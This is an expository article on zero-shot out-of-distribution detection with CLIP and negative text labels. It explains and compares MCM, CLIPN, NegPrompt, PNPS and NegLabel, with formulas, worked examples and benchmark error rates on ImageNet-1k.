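# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with negative text labels, in images and in other kinds of data

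## Detecting inputs from unknown classes with a model that compares images and text

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A standard list in research is ImageNet-1k, which names 1,000 kinds of animal, object and scene. It does not include the Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, so a classifier limited to this list must give a photograph of one the wrong name. People make the same mistake. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found a photograph of a Denison barb labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet's own validation set. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the listed classes, so that a system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person.

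The classifier's confidence is only a weak warning that an input is unknown, because neural networks often assign unknown inputs to a known class with high confidence (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). Models that compare images with text allow another approach, since they accept any words, not only the names of the known classes. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegLabel, which compares each image with the known names and with thousands of other words, and counts resemblance to the other words as evidence that the image is unknown.

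### Which inputs count as unknown

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the user has named, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The word "distribution" originally referred to a classifier's training data, which is misleading for large pretrained models. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines both terms by the class names of the task rather than by the pretraining data. For example, a photograph of a Denison barb is OOD until the user adds that fish to the list of classes, even if the model was trained on thousands of captioned photographs of it from the web.

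In zero-shot OOD detection, the detector has only a pretrained model and the ID class names. *NegRefine* (2025), a later refinement of NegLabel, defines the task as having no training images for adjusting the model or the wording of its text inputs. One pretrained model can therefore serve many tasks, and each new task requires only a new list of names.

New images can differ from familiar ones in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes occur, such as a car turning up among animals. Covariate shift is a change in how the same classes look, such as a dog appearing in a blurry photograph. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts the blurry photograph as ID because it still shows a dog. A good detector should react to semantic shift and ignore covariate shift.

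Unknown classes also differ in how close they are to the known ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes that include mammals, trees and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers are far from these classes (far-OOD). Images from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, deer and trucks, are close to them (near-OOD) and much harder to reject.

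### How CLIP compares an image with a class name

Most zero-shot detectors for images build on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors of the same length (512 numbers in CLIP-B/16). Training the encoders together gives matching images and texts similar vectors.

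The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step the two networks process a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion possible combinations of an image and a text, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For each image, the networks assign a probability to every text in the batch, and the training objective penalises any probability given to the wrong texts. The same is done for each text over all the images. Over many batches, the vectors of real pairs move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart.

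The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector $h$ and a text vector $e$ it is

$$\cos(h,e)=\frac{h\cdot e}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify an image without further training, the user encodes each class name once, encodes the image, and picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. A bare name works less well than a sentence because captions on the web are seldom one word long and a single word can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" can mean a machine or a bird, and each has its own class. Radford and colleagues therefore put each name into a prompt template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates added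 another 3.5%. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

CLIP's cosines occupy only a small part of the available range. Jiang and colleagues give typical values of about 0.3 for an image with its matching text and 0.1 for an image with some other text. A function called the softmax turns such values into shares that sum to 1, and a divisor called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it reacts to differences. With $K$ class names, the share of name $k$ is

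$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\cos(h,e_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(h,e_j)/\tau)}.$$

If an image has a cosine of 0.3 with one name and 0.1 with each of the other 999, the matching name gets a share of 0.12% at $\tau=1$, hardly more than the 0.1% it would get if all the cosines were equal. At $\tau=0.01$ it gets 99.9998%. Real images seldom match one name so clearly, but lowering the temperature also magnifies small gaps. A name whose cosine is 0.02 higher than a rival's gets 1.02 times the rival's share at $\tau=1$ and 7.4 times at $\tau=0.01$. CLIP learned its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier applied to the cosines at 100, which corresponds to $\tau=0.01$.

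The temperature $\tau$ does not change which name scores highest for a given image, so it does not affect classification. It does affect detection, because a detector compares scores between images, and changing $\tau$ can reverse the order of two images' scores.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Softmax probabilities always sum to 1 over the names in the list, so if the list contains only ID names, every image gets a best match, however poor. A detector therefore needs a separate rule for rejecting images. It computes a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$, accepts the image as ID if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$, and rejects it otherwise. It then assigns each accepted image to the class with the closest name. Zero-shot methods share this rule but compute $S$ differently.

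Computing the score requires only the pretrained model and the class names, but choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also requires knowing how ID images score. Benchmarks use the scores of the ID test images for this. A user with no ID images would have to guess the threshold, so published error rates at a fixed threshold depend on slightly more information than "zero-shot" suggests.

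Researchers report two measures above all. Suppose that a detector gives these scores to 20 ID images and 20 OOD images:

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 18 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The 20 ID images and 20 OOD images form 400 pairs. The ten ID images at 0.90 score higher than all 20 OOD images, in 200 pairs, and the other ten score higher than only the 18 lowest-scoring OOD images, in 180 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 380/400, or 95%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

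FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID images through. Nineteen of the 20 ID images score 0.70 or more, so the threshold is 0.70. Two of the 20 OOD images also pass it, so the FPR95 is 10%.

That calculation treats ID as the "positive" class. Some researchers treat OOD as positive instead, so a true positive rate of 95% means that the detector catches 19 of the 20 OOD images. To do that in the example, it must reject every image with a score up to 0.80, including ten ID images. The false positive rate is then 50%, although the detector and its scores haven't changed. AUROC stays at 95% because swapping the classes also reverses the direction of the score, so each of the 400 pairs counts as before.

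*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both conventions in use, along with papers that state neither, so two columns headed "FPR95" may hold different quantities. The declared positive class does not always show which quantity is reported. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID data. It is safest to check which group of inputs the 95% refers to. Ming and colleagues, like Huang and Li before them, apply it to ID inputs, which has the practical advantage that the threshold does not change with the unknown images.

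A detector can look much better on one of the two measures than on the other. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an older method, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using images of house numbers as the unknown inputs. Its AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of ID images, it accepted 50.9% of the house numbers.

### The standard test and its harder versions

The usual large-scale test takes ImageNet-1k as ID and four other collections as OOD. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, built it from categories they judged to be absent from ImageNet-1k. They took plants from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs; scenes from SUN and Places, two scene databases; and the whole of Textures, which shows surfaces and patterns. Papers commonly report the average over the four, which can hide large differences between them. Huang and Li's own detector, which requires training, had an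 average FPR95 of 40.0%, with 9.3% on iNaturalist, 40.6% on SUN, 49.5% on Places and 60.4% on Textures.

Some of the images in these collections are not OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each commonly used set and looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including objects in the background. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Other overlaps are accidental, as when an image of a "striped" texture shows a zebra.

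| OOD set | Content | Images | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 nature scenes | 10,000 | no figure |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| SSB-hard | 980 ImageNet-21K classes | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 64 classes | 5,879 | none, by individual inspection |

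These errors lower the scores of good detectors most. A detector that recognises the hay in a hayfield image and correctly accepts it scores worse than a weaker one that misses the hay and rejects the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images, the measured error rate fell by more than half in some cases. Small differences between methods on Places or Textures are therefore poor evidence that one method is better.

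SSB-hard and NINCO, the last two rows of the table, are the usual near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO and checked every image by eye. With 1,000 ID classes, there is no obvious line between near and far OOD, so Zhang and colleagues put a set in the near-OOD group if existing detectors did badly on it.

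That order no longer fully holds on current models. Rozumnyi and colleagues took EVA02-L, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, and chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each OOD set. The FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist, 16.9% on NINCO, 21.2% on Textures, 25.3% on Places and 33.1% on SSB-hard. NINCO, the carefully cleaned near-OOD set, was easier than Textures and Places, which are supposed to be easy, probably partly because those two sets still contain ID objects.

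The study's own set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is harder than all of these. It began with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly belonged to some other identifiable class, such as the Denison barb. EVA02-L's best FPR95 on this set was 65.0%, and no method in the study, with or without text, got below 51%. With 655 images, the margin of error on these figures is up to about four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap from the older sets.

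Part of the reason may be where the images come from. NINCO's images, for example, did not come from the process that produced ImageNet-1k, so they may differ from the ID images in style as well as content. A detector could then score well by reacting to this covariate shift. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, the ID and OOD images went through the same collection process, so a detector has far fewer differences to use besides class.

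## Scores from known class names, guessed names and negated prompts

Before and alongside NegLabel, researchers tried several other ways of using text to reject images of unknown classes. Some compared the image only with the known class names. Others added names for the unknown classes or negated versions of the known names.

### The best match among the known names

Ming and colleagues built the simplest of these detectors, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). It puts each of the $K$ ID names into the sentence "this is a photo of a ..." and computes the softmax share $p_k$ of each name. The score is the largest share:

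$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_{k}\,p_k.$$

Ming and colleagues set $\tau=1$, a hundred times the temperature CLIP learned. This makes the shares almost equal, but detection only requires the largest share to be slightly higher for ID images than for OOD images.

A short approximation shows what the score measures at this temperature. Since the cosines are small and close together, the largest share is roughly

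$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+s_{\max}-\bar{s}\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the image's highest cosine and $\bar{s}$ is its average cosine over all the ID names. MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best name stands out from the average name. Take one image with a highest cosine of 0.28 and an average of 0.22, and another with 0.26 and 0.15. The highest cosine alone favours the first image, while MCM favours the second.

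Ming and colleagues argued for the softmax by observing that an OOD image has similar cosines with all the ID names, whereas an ID image has one cosine clearly higher than the rest. The highest cosines of ID and OOD images overlap considerably, so the gap between an image's highest cosine and its others separates the two groups better.

They also proved a conditional guarantee. Suppose that for every OOD image the second-highest cosine, $s_2$, exceeds the average over all names except the best one by less than $\delta$. Let $\gamma_0$ be the threshold on the raw highest cosine and $\gamma$ the threshold on the softmax score. Then the softmax accepts no more OOD images than the raw cosine does, provided that $\tau$ is greater than

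$$T=\frac{\gamma(K-1)(\gamma_0+\delta-s_2)}{K\gamma-1}.$$

For a task with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated $\gamma_0=0.26$, $\delta=0.03$, $s_2=0.23$ and $\gamma=0.011$, which gives $T\approx0.65$, below 1. This result depends heavily on rounding, since with $\gamma=0.0105$ the bound would be about 1.25 and the guarantee would not cover $\tau=1$.

With ImageNet-1k as ID and the four usual OOD sets, applying MCM's softmax to the raw cosine scores lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7% and raised AUROC from 83.6% to 90.8%. But with a set of pet breeds as ID, it raised FPR95 from 0.1% to 1.7%. MCM's error rate also rose with longer class lists, from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.6% with 100.

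MCM came close to detectors that learn from ID images but did not beat all of them. Ming and colleagues got an FPR95 of 35.9% by training a linear classifier on the same CLIP model's image vectors and applying an older score called Energy.

MCM's main weakness is that it compares an image only with the ID names, so it can't detect that another name would fit better. Suppose the ID names are "dog", "car" and "ship", and a photograph of a wolf has cosines of 0.26, 0.15 and 0.15 with them. A photograph of a dog could have the same three cosines, and MCM would then give both images the same score at any temperature. If the list also contained "wolf", with a cosine of 0.30 for the wolf photograph, the share of "dog" for that photograph at $\tau=0.01$ would fall from over 99.99% to 1.8%.

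In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) consider images that are close to one ID class and far from the rest both common and difficult. These images matter less when there are few ID classes. MCM's FPR95 was only 5.0% on a test with ten ID classes and 20 similar OOD classes, including pairs such as dog and wolf.

### The names of the actual unknown classes

A year before MCM, Fort and colleagues had already tried adding the missing names. They gave CLIP the names of the ID classes and those of the OOD classes in the test, applied one softmax over both groups, and added up the shares of the ID names:

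$$S(x)=\sum_{k\in\mathrm{ID}}p_k .$$

With ID names alone this sum is 1 for every image, so the OOD names make the score possible in the first place. The experiment involved no training and no example images of either group. These are the AUROC values:

| ID set | OOD set | Added names | ID names only | With added names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 class names | 69.5% | 94.7% |
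| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | "number" | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | "number" | 96.9% | 99.95% |

The two values of 94.7% are the same result, because both tests use the same images and the same 110 names, and swapping the roles of the two groups only changes each score from $p$ to $1-p$. For comparison, one of the researchers picked out the CIFAR-10 images by hand from a set of 3,780 of these small images and reached an average AUROC of 95.9%.

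These figures show how well CLIP can do when it is given the names of the unknown classes. In most applications, nobody knows those names. Ming and colleagues raised this objection and added that the total share of the OOD names is not a true probability that the image is OOD. The experiment is therefore best treated as an upper reference for methods that have to find their own words, though not as a strict limit, since other words might work better than the official class names.

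Fort and colleagues, however, had in mind applications where people can name the likely outliers but have no pictures of them. The added words also do not have to match the unknown classes exactly. For the house numbers, the general word "number" was enough, without a separate name for each digit.

### Guessing names for each image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, replaced the true OOD names with guesses. Their method, ZOC, adds a text generator to CLIP's image encoder and trains it to describe images. For each test image, the generator produces words for what the picture might show. ZOC computes its score by comparing the image with both the ID names and these words.

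The guessed names helped on small tasks. In a test that splits the ten CIFAR-10 classes into known and unknown groups, ZOC reached an AUROC of 93%, compared with 88% for a softmax over the ID names. On a similar split of CIFAR-100, it reached 82.1%, compared with 78.1%. Some unknown images still resembled a known class too closely. Esmaeilpour and colleagues traced most of the errors on koalas to the known labels "orangutan" and "German shepherd".

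With 1,000 ID classes, words that accurately describe an ID image can compete with the image's own class name. ImageNet-1k lists dogs by breed. For a photograph of a known breed, the generator may well produce "dog", "puppy" or a synonym of the breed name. These words may not be on the ID list, in which case a filter that deletes exact matches leaves them in. They then take softmax probability from the correct breed and make a known image look unknown. Fewer guesses are safe when there are more ID classes and the distinctions between them are finer.

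Ming and colleagues pointed out that ZOC cannot guarantee that its guessed labels don't overlap with the ID classes. They built a stronger version of ZOC, with a better generator and a filter, but their own method, MCM, still did better on all four OOD sets in a test with only 20 ID classes. That comparison relies on their implementation of ZOC, a competing method. Wang and colleagues judged ZOC too unreliable to scale to ImageNet-1k.

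ZOC also takes more computation to run because it generates and encodes new words for each image, while MCM encodes its sentences once and reuses the vectors. If ZOC's generator describes an image badly, the detector has poor alternatives to the known class names.

### Why "not a cat" works poorly in CLIP

A user who knows the class name "cat" can write the negated prompt "not a photo of a cat" without guessing what the image shows instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted prompts with this meaning, but found that this wording failed. In their test, it matched a photograph of a cat better than one of a tiger.

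Two other experiments support this. Wang and colleagues compared the dog images in CIFAR-10 with ordinary and negated texts about dogs and cats. A model that handled negation correctly would give these images higher similarities to the "dog" and "no cat" texts, but CLIP's similarities for all four kinds of text overlapped. Earlier, Fort and colleagues put "the opposite of" before each ID name and used the results as OOD labels. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 61.4%, worse than the 69.5% from the ID names alone. In the reverse test, it was 71.9%, compared with 89.2% from the ID names alone.

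CLIP's training suggests a reason. The encoders have to find the right caption among thousands, which mainly requires matching the things the caption mentions, and people seldom caption a photograph with what it lacks. As a result, the word "cat" influences the text vector far more than the word "not".

Even for a model that understands "not" perfectly, matching one negated prompt does not indicate that an image is OOD. With 1,000 ID classes, a photograph of a known dog breed fits 999 of the negated prompts. The detector has to check whether the negation holds for every ID class, or at least for the class that fits the image best.

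### Training a second text encoder for "no"

Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems in CLIPN. They kept CLIP's image and text encoders fixed and trained a copy of the text encoder to represent negated texts. They trained it on CC-3M, about three million captioned images from the web, so CLIPN needs no images of the ID classes.

The negated texts began as captions with phrases such as "a photo without" in front. In the final version, Wang and colleagues replaced these phrases with 16 learned vectors, which the encoder receives in place of words. For an image $i$ and a caption $j$, let $e_j$ be the vector of the ordinary caption and $e_j^{\mathrm{no}}$ the vector of its negation. CLIPN computes the probability that the negation is the better fit:

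$$p^{\mathrm{no}}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,e^{\mathrm{no}}_j)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(h_i,e_j)/\tau)+\exp(\cos(h_i,e^{\mathrm{no}}_j)/\tau)}.$$

Training pushes this probability towards 0 when the caption belongs to the image and towards 1 when it belongs to another image. The target of 1 is sometimes wrong because a caption may fit two images in a batch, for example if both show a dog on a beach. Another training objective pushes the vectors of each caption and its negation apart.

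At test time, CLIPN computes the ordinary share $p_k$ of each ID name and the probability $p^{\mathrm{no}}_k$ that its negation fits better. The more successful of its two scores, called agreeing-to-differ, keeps only the part of each share that the negation does not contradict:

$$S(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,(1-p^{\mathrm{no}}_k).$$

Suppose "dog", "car" and "ship" have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their negations have probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The score is $0.18+0.03+0.01=0.22$, and the remaining 0.78 is the probability of an unknown class.

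CLIPN can decide without a threshold chosen from ID images by rejecting the image if the unknown class has a higher probability than every ID name. In the example, the unknown class has 0.78 and the highest ID name has 0.6, so CLIPN rejects the image. But this rule is lenient when one ID name has most of the probability, which is also where MCM is weak. If "dog" had a share of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the unknown class would get at most 0.73, and CLIPN would accept the image although "no dog" fits it better than "dog". The other scoring rule, competing-to-win, checks only the negation of the best-matching class, so it would reject the image.

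With ImageNet-1k as ID, agreeing-to-differ had an average false-positive rate of 31.1% at the usual 95% threshold (FPR95) and an AUROC of 93.1%, while competing-to-win had 38.6% and 86.4%. Learned vectors worked better than handwritten "no" phrases on three of the four OOD sets, but did slightly worse on Textures with agreeing-to-differ.

CLIPN's improvement over MCM's 42.7% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues copied that figure from the MCM paper but ran CLIPN on a CLIP model trained on a different collection of images, LAION-2B. Their table also gives an FPR95 of 52.5% for MaxLogit, which should rank images by the highest cosine alone. Ming and colleagues measured 69.1% for the highest cosine on the CLIP model they used. Differences in models and prompts can therefore change FPR95 by more than the 11.6 points that separate CLIPN from MCM.

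CLIPN improved on every score that Wang and colleagues ran themselves on the same model, so the second encoder seems to help. They left open whether it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs.

### Learning negative prompts from images of the known classes

In Learn to Say No (LSN), Nie and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained only the prompts, using images of the ID classes. They learned one positive prompt that all the classes share and a separate set of negative prompts for each class. The detector uses the image's similarity to both kinds of prompt.

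Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed NegPrompt, whose negative prompts are shared too. Each is a series of learned vectors followed by a class name, so one prompt works with any name. Training takes 16 images per ID class and has two stages. The first learns a positive prompt with an existing technique, CoOp, which adjusts the wording vectors until images match their class names. The second keeps the positive prompt fixed and learns two negative prompts with three objectives:

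- Each ID image should be equally similar to all the negative prompts.
- Each negative prompt should stay near the positive prompt for the same class.
- The two negative prompts for a class should differ from each other.

Li and colleagues describe the first objective as pushing the negative prompts away from the ID images. The formula does not guarantee this, because an image equally similar to every negative prompt satisfies it, whether those similarities are low or high. In their measurements, however, ID images were on average more similar to the positive prompts, and images from each of the four OOD sets were on average more similar to the negative ones.

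The score is computed like MCM's, as the largest share that any ID class receives, but the denominator also includes the negative prompts. For 1,000 ID classes, the denominator covers 1,000 positive texts and 2,000 negative ones. An OOD image that resembles "dog" may resemble a negative prompt for "dog" even more, which lowers its score.

NegPrompt had an average FPR95 of 23.0% on ImageNet-1k. CoOp is the natural comparison, because it learns from the same kind of images but has no negative prompts. Li and colleagues list CoOp's average as 51.7%, but their four figures for it average 38.9%, so NegPrompt lowers FPR95 by about 16 points rather than the 28 they report.

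The prompts also transferred to new class names. When Li and colleagues trained on images from only 100 of the 1,000 classes and inserted the other 900 names afterwards, the FPR95 rose only to 25.9%. The order of training mattered much more, because learning positive and negative prompts at the same time produced an FPR95 of 90.1%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) presents PNPS, a method that takes the content of its prompts from a language model. PNPS sorts the ID classes into groups, such as large carnivores, and asks the language model what distinguishes each class from the others in its group. For the tiger, one answer is striped fur, which gives the positive prompt "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur" and the negative prompt "a photo of a wolf, which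 has no striped fur".

A negative prompt in PNPS thus still describes a known class. It is meant to mark the boundary between known classes, such as wolf and tiger, in the hope that sharper boundaries also make unknown classes easier to notice. CLIP's text encoder may miss the meaning of "no", as He and colleagues acknowledge, so they use labelled ID images to train an adjustment to the text and image vectors. They then train a graph neural network, which passes information from the prompts to patches of the image, and compute the final score from the patches.

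With CIFAR-100 as ID, the GPT-4o version of PNPS had an average AUROC of 93.8% over four OOD sets, compared with 90.6% for NegPrompt. The advantage was smallest on the near-OOD set, CIFAR-10, where the FPR95 was 49.8% for PNPS and 50.0% for NegPrompt, a difference well within the variation between runs. The choice of language model made little difference to the average AUROC, which ranged from 92.1% to 93.8% across five models. Without the graph network, the optimised prompts did slightly worse than CLIPN, so the language model's descriptions cannot account for most of the improvement.

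### What each method needs

The error rates above compare methods that start from very different information.

| Method | What it trains | ID images | OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | None | None |
| Fort and colleagues' added names | Nothing | None | The true names |
| ZOC | A text generator, on other images | None | Guesses for each image |
| CLIPN | A second text encoder, on CC-3M | None | None |
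| LSN | Positive and negative prompts | Yes | None |
| NegPrompt | Positive and negative prompts | 16 per class | None |
| PNPS | Vector adjustments and a graph network | Yes, labelled | None |

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, counts a method as zero-shot if it uses no ID images at any stage, even if it trains on other data. ZOC and CLIPN qualify, although both involve substantial training. LSN, NegPrompt and PNPS do not qualify because they use ID images.

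The difference matters most when the list of known classes changes. With MCM or CLIPN, a user adds a class by encoding its name. A user can do the same with NegPrompt's learned prompts, though accuracy drops slightly if NegPrompt was not trained on images of the new class. PNPS needs new descriptions from the language model and labelled images of the class for training.

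## How NegLabel selects its labels and computes its score

Fort and colleagues showed that CLIP rejects unknown images far better when it is also given the names of the unknown classes, but users rarely know those names. NegLabel instead uses 10,000 dictionary words that are unlike the known class names. With so many words, some will probably fit an unknown image better than any known class name does, even if none is the correct name. Jiang and colleagues select the words before seeing any test images and leave CLIP's encoders unchanged.

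### Selecting words far from the known classes

The candidates come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Jiang and colleagues keep only its nouns and adjectives, because most other words either have a corresponding noun or adjective or do not refer to anything specific. This leaves tens of thousands of candidates. Each candidate and each ID name goes into the template "The nice {label}.", and CLIP's text encoder converts the phrases into vectors.

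The selection procedure, NegMining, then measures how far each candidate is from the ID names. The distance between two texts is the negative of their cosine similarity, so less similar texts are further apart. For a candidate with vector $\tilde e_i$ and ID names with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the distance to the whole ID set is

$$d_i=\operatorname{percentile}_{5\%}\left\{-\cos(\tilde e_i,e_k)\right\}_{k=1}^{K}.$$

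NegMining sorts each candidate's distances to all the ID names from smallest to largest and takes the value 5% of the way through the list. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name. The 10,000 candidates with the largest values become the negative labels.

Using a percentile instead of the distance to the closest ID name prevents a single unusual ID name from excluding many useful words. ImageNet-1k, for example, has a "daisy" class but few other flowers. If only the closest name counted, "daisy" could push hundreds of flower names down the ranking, although those names would help to reject photographs of other plants. Under the percentile rule, a flower name drops only if about 50 ID names are close to it. The disadvantage is that NegMining can also select a near-synonym of "daisy", even though a negative label should not resemble any known class, because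 it ignores how close the closest names are.

The choice of rule makes a modest difference. With ImageNet-1k as ID and the four usual OOD sets, the closest-name rule gave an average FPR95 of 26.8%, compared with 25.4% for the 5th percentile. Most of the gain was on Textures. Every percentile Jiang and colleagues tried from the 5th to the 70th gave between 25.4% and 25.8%. The two rules are nearly the same for short ID lists, since the 5th percentile of 20 distances is close to the smallest one.

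The source of the candidates matters more. When Jiang and colleagues drew 70,000 candidates from another list of English words and selected 10,000 of them in the same way, FPR95 rose to 30.6%. It was 47.8% with the titles of English Wikipedia articles and 54.7% with French titles. Both Wikipedia versions did worse than MCM, which had 43.9% in their comparison, although they describe the method as robust across sources and languages.

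A dictionary this large may contain the names of classes that a benchmark treats as unknown. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the dictionary is broad enough, just as researchers accept zero-shot tests of CLIP even though CLIP's training data may have included similar images. The comparison is reasonable in that NegMining is not given a list of the OOD names and selects words only by their distance from the ID names. A user who expects particular unknown classes can add their names by hand.

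NegMining compares candidate words with the ID class names, although the detector will later compare words with images. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing words far from the ID images themselves would seem better, but a zero-shot method has no such images. They assume that CLIP's training has made each class name a good stand-in for images of its class.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, tested how much accuracy NegLabel loses by selecting words with class names instead of images. They averaged the vectors of 16 images for each ID class and measured how far the class's own name was from that average. They kept a word only if, for every class, it was further from the average image than the class's name was, and ranked the remaining words by their total extra distance. This lowered average FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1% and raised AUROC from 94.2%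 to 94.6%, so selecting by names alone loses little accuracy. Selecting by names does seem to require more words, because NegLabel's FPR95 was 30.4% with 2,000 words, the standard number Xu and colleagues used. Their selection needs ID images, so it is not zero-shot.

### Turning the similarities into a score

For a test image with vector $h$, NegLabel computes the cosine similarity to each of the $K$ ID names and each of the $M$ negative labels. Its score is the part of the total softmax probability that goes to the ID names:

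$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(h,e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(h,e_i)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\cos(h,\tilde e_j)/\tau)}.$$

This is the formula Fort and colleagues used, except that the selected words replace the true OOD names and Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to $\tau=0.01$.

The score is $1/(1+N/P)$, where $P$ is the sum over the ID names and $N$ is the sum over the negative labels. If one term dominates each sum, the score depends almost entirely on the difference between the highest ID cosine and the highest negative cosine. At $\tau=0.01$, the score is 0.95 if the highest ID cosine is larger by 0.03, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.05 if the highest negative cosine is larger by 0.03.

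MCM uses the largest share of any single ID name, whereas NegLabel adds up the shares of all ID names, because CLIP often gives similar classes nearly equal cosines. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a cosine of 0.28 with both "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", two ImageNet classes, and 0.24 with the closest negative label. The two breeds split the probability, so the largest single share is only 0.50. Their sum is 0.99, which correctly indicates a known class even though the cosines don't identify which one.

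Jiang and colleagues show a more unusual case from ImageNet, a husky wearing a shark costume. CLIP classifies the image as a great white shark and also does not clearly separate husky from malamute. All three are ID names, so the confusion does not lower the sum. They also say the sum keeps the detector stable on sketches and other unfamiliar image styles, where CLIP's classification gets worse.

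### A worked example

Suppose there are only two ID names and two negative labels. Images A and C show known classes, and image B shows an unknown one.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines with the ID names | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.23, 0.21 |
| Cosines with the negative labels | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.15 |
| MCM, $\tau=1$ | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| MCM, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
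| NegLabel, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.9999 | 0.053 | 0.998 |

At $\tau=0.01$, each cosine is multiplied by 100 before the exponential. The NegLabel score of image A is therefore

$$S(A)=\frac{e^{30}+e^{22}}{e^{30}+e^{22}+e^{20}+e^{18}}\approx0.9999,$$

and that of image B is

$$S(B)=\frac{e^{23}+e^{21}}{e^{23}+e^{21}+e^{26}+e^{19}}\approx0.053.$$

MCM also ranks A above B, because one ID name stands out more clearly for A. It cannot separate B from C, because their cosines with the ID names are the same. NegLabel separates them because a negative label fits B better than either ID name does, while the negative labels fit C badly. Image C could be a poor photograph of a known object, so that it matches the object's class name only moderately but matches no other label better.

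### Averaging over 100 groups

With 10,000 negative labels instead of two, a known image can get a low score in two ways. One negative label may fit it better than its own class name. Xu and colleagues found an ImageNet picture of a triceratops for which "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, scored higher than "triceratops". Thousands of moderate similarities can also add up, even if no single negative label fits better than the class name. At $\tau=0.01$, 10,000 labels with a cosine of 0.20 each have the same combined weight as one label with a cosine of 0.292.

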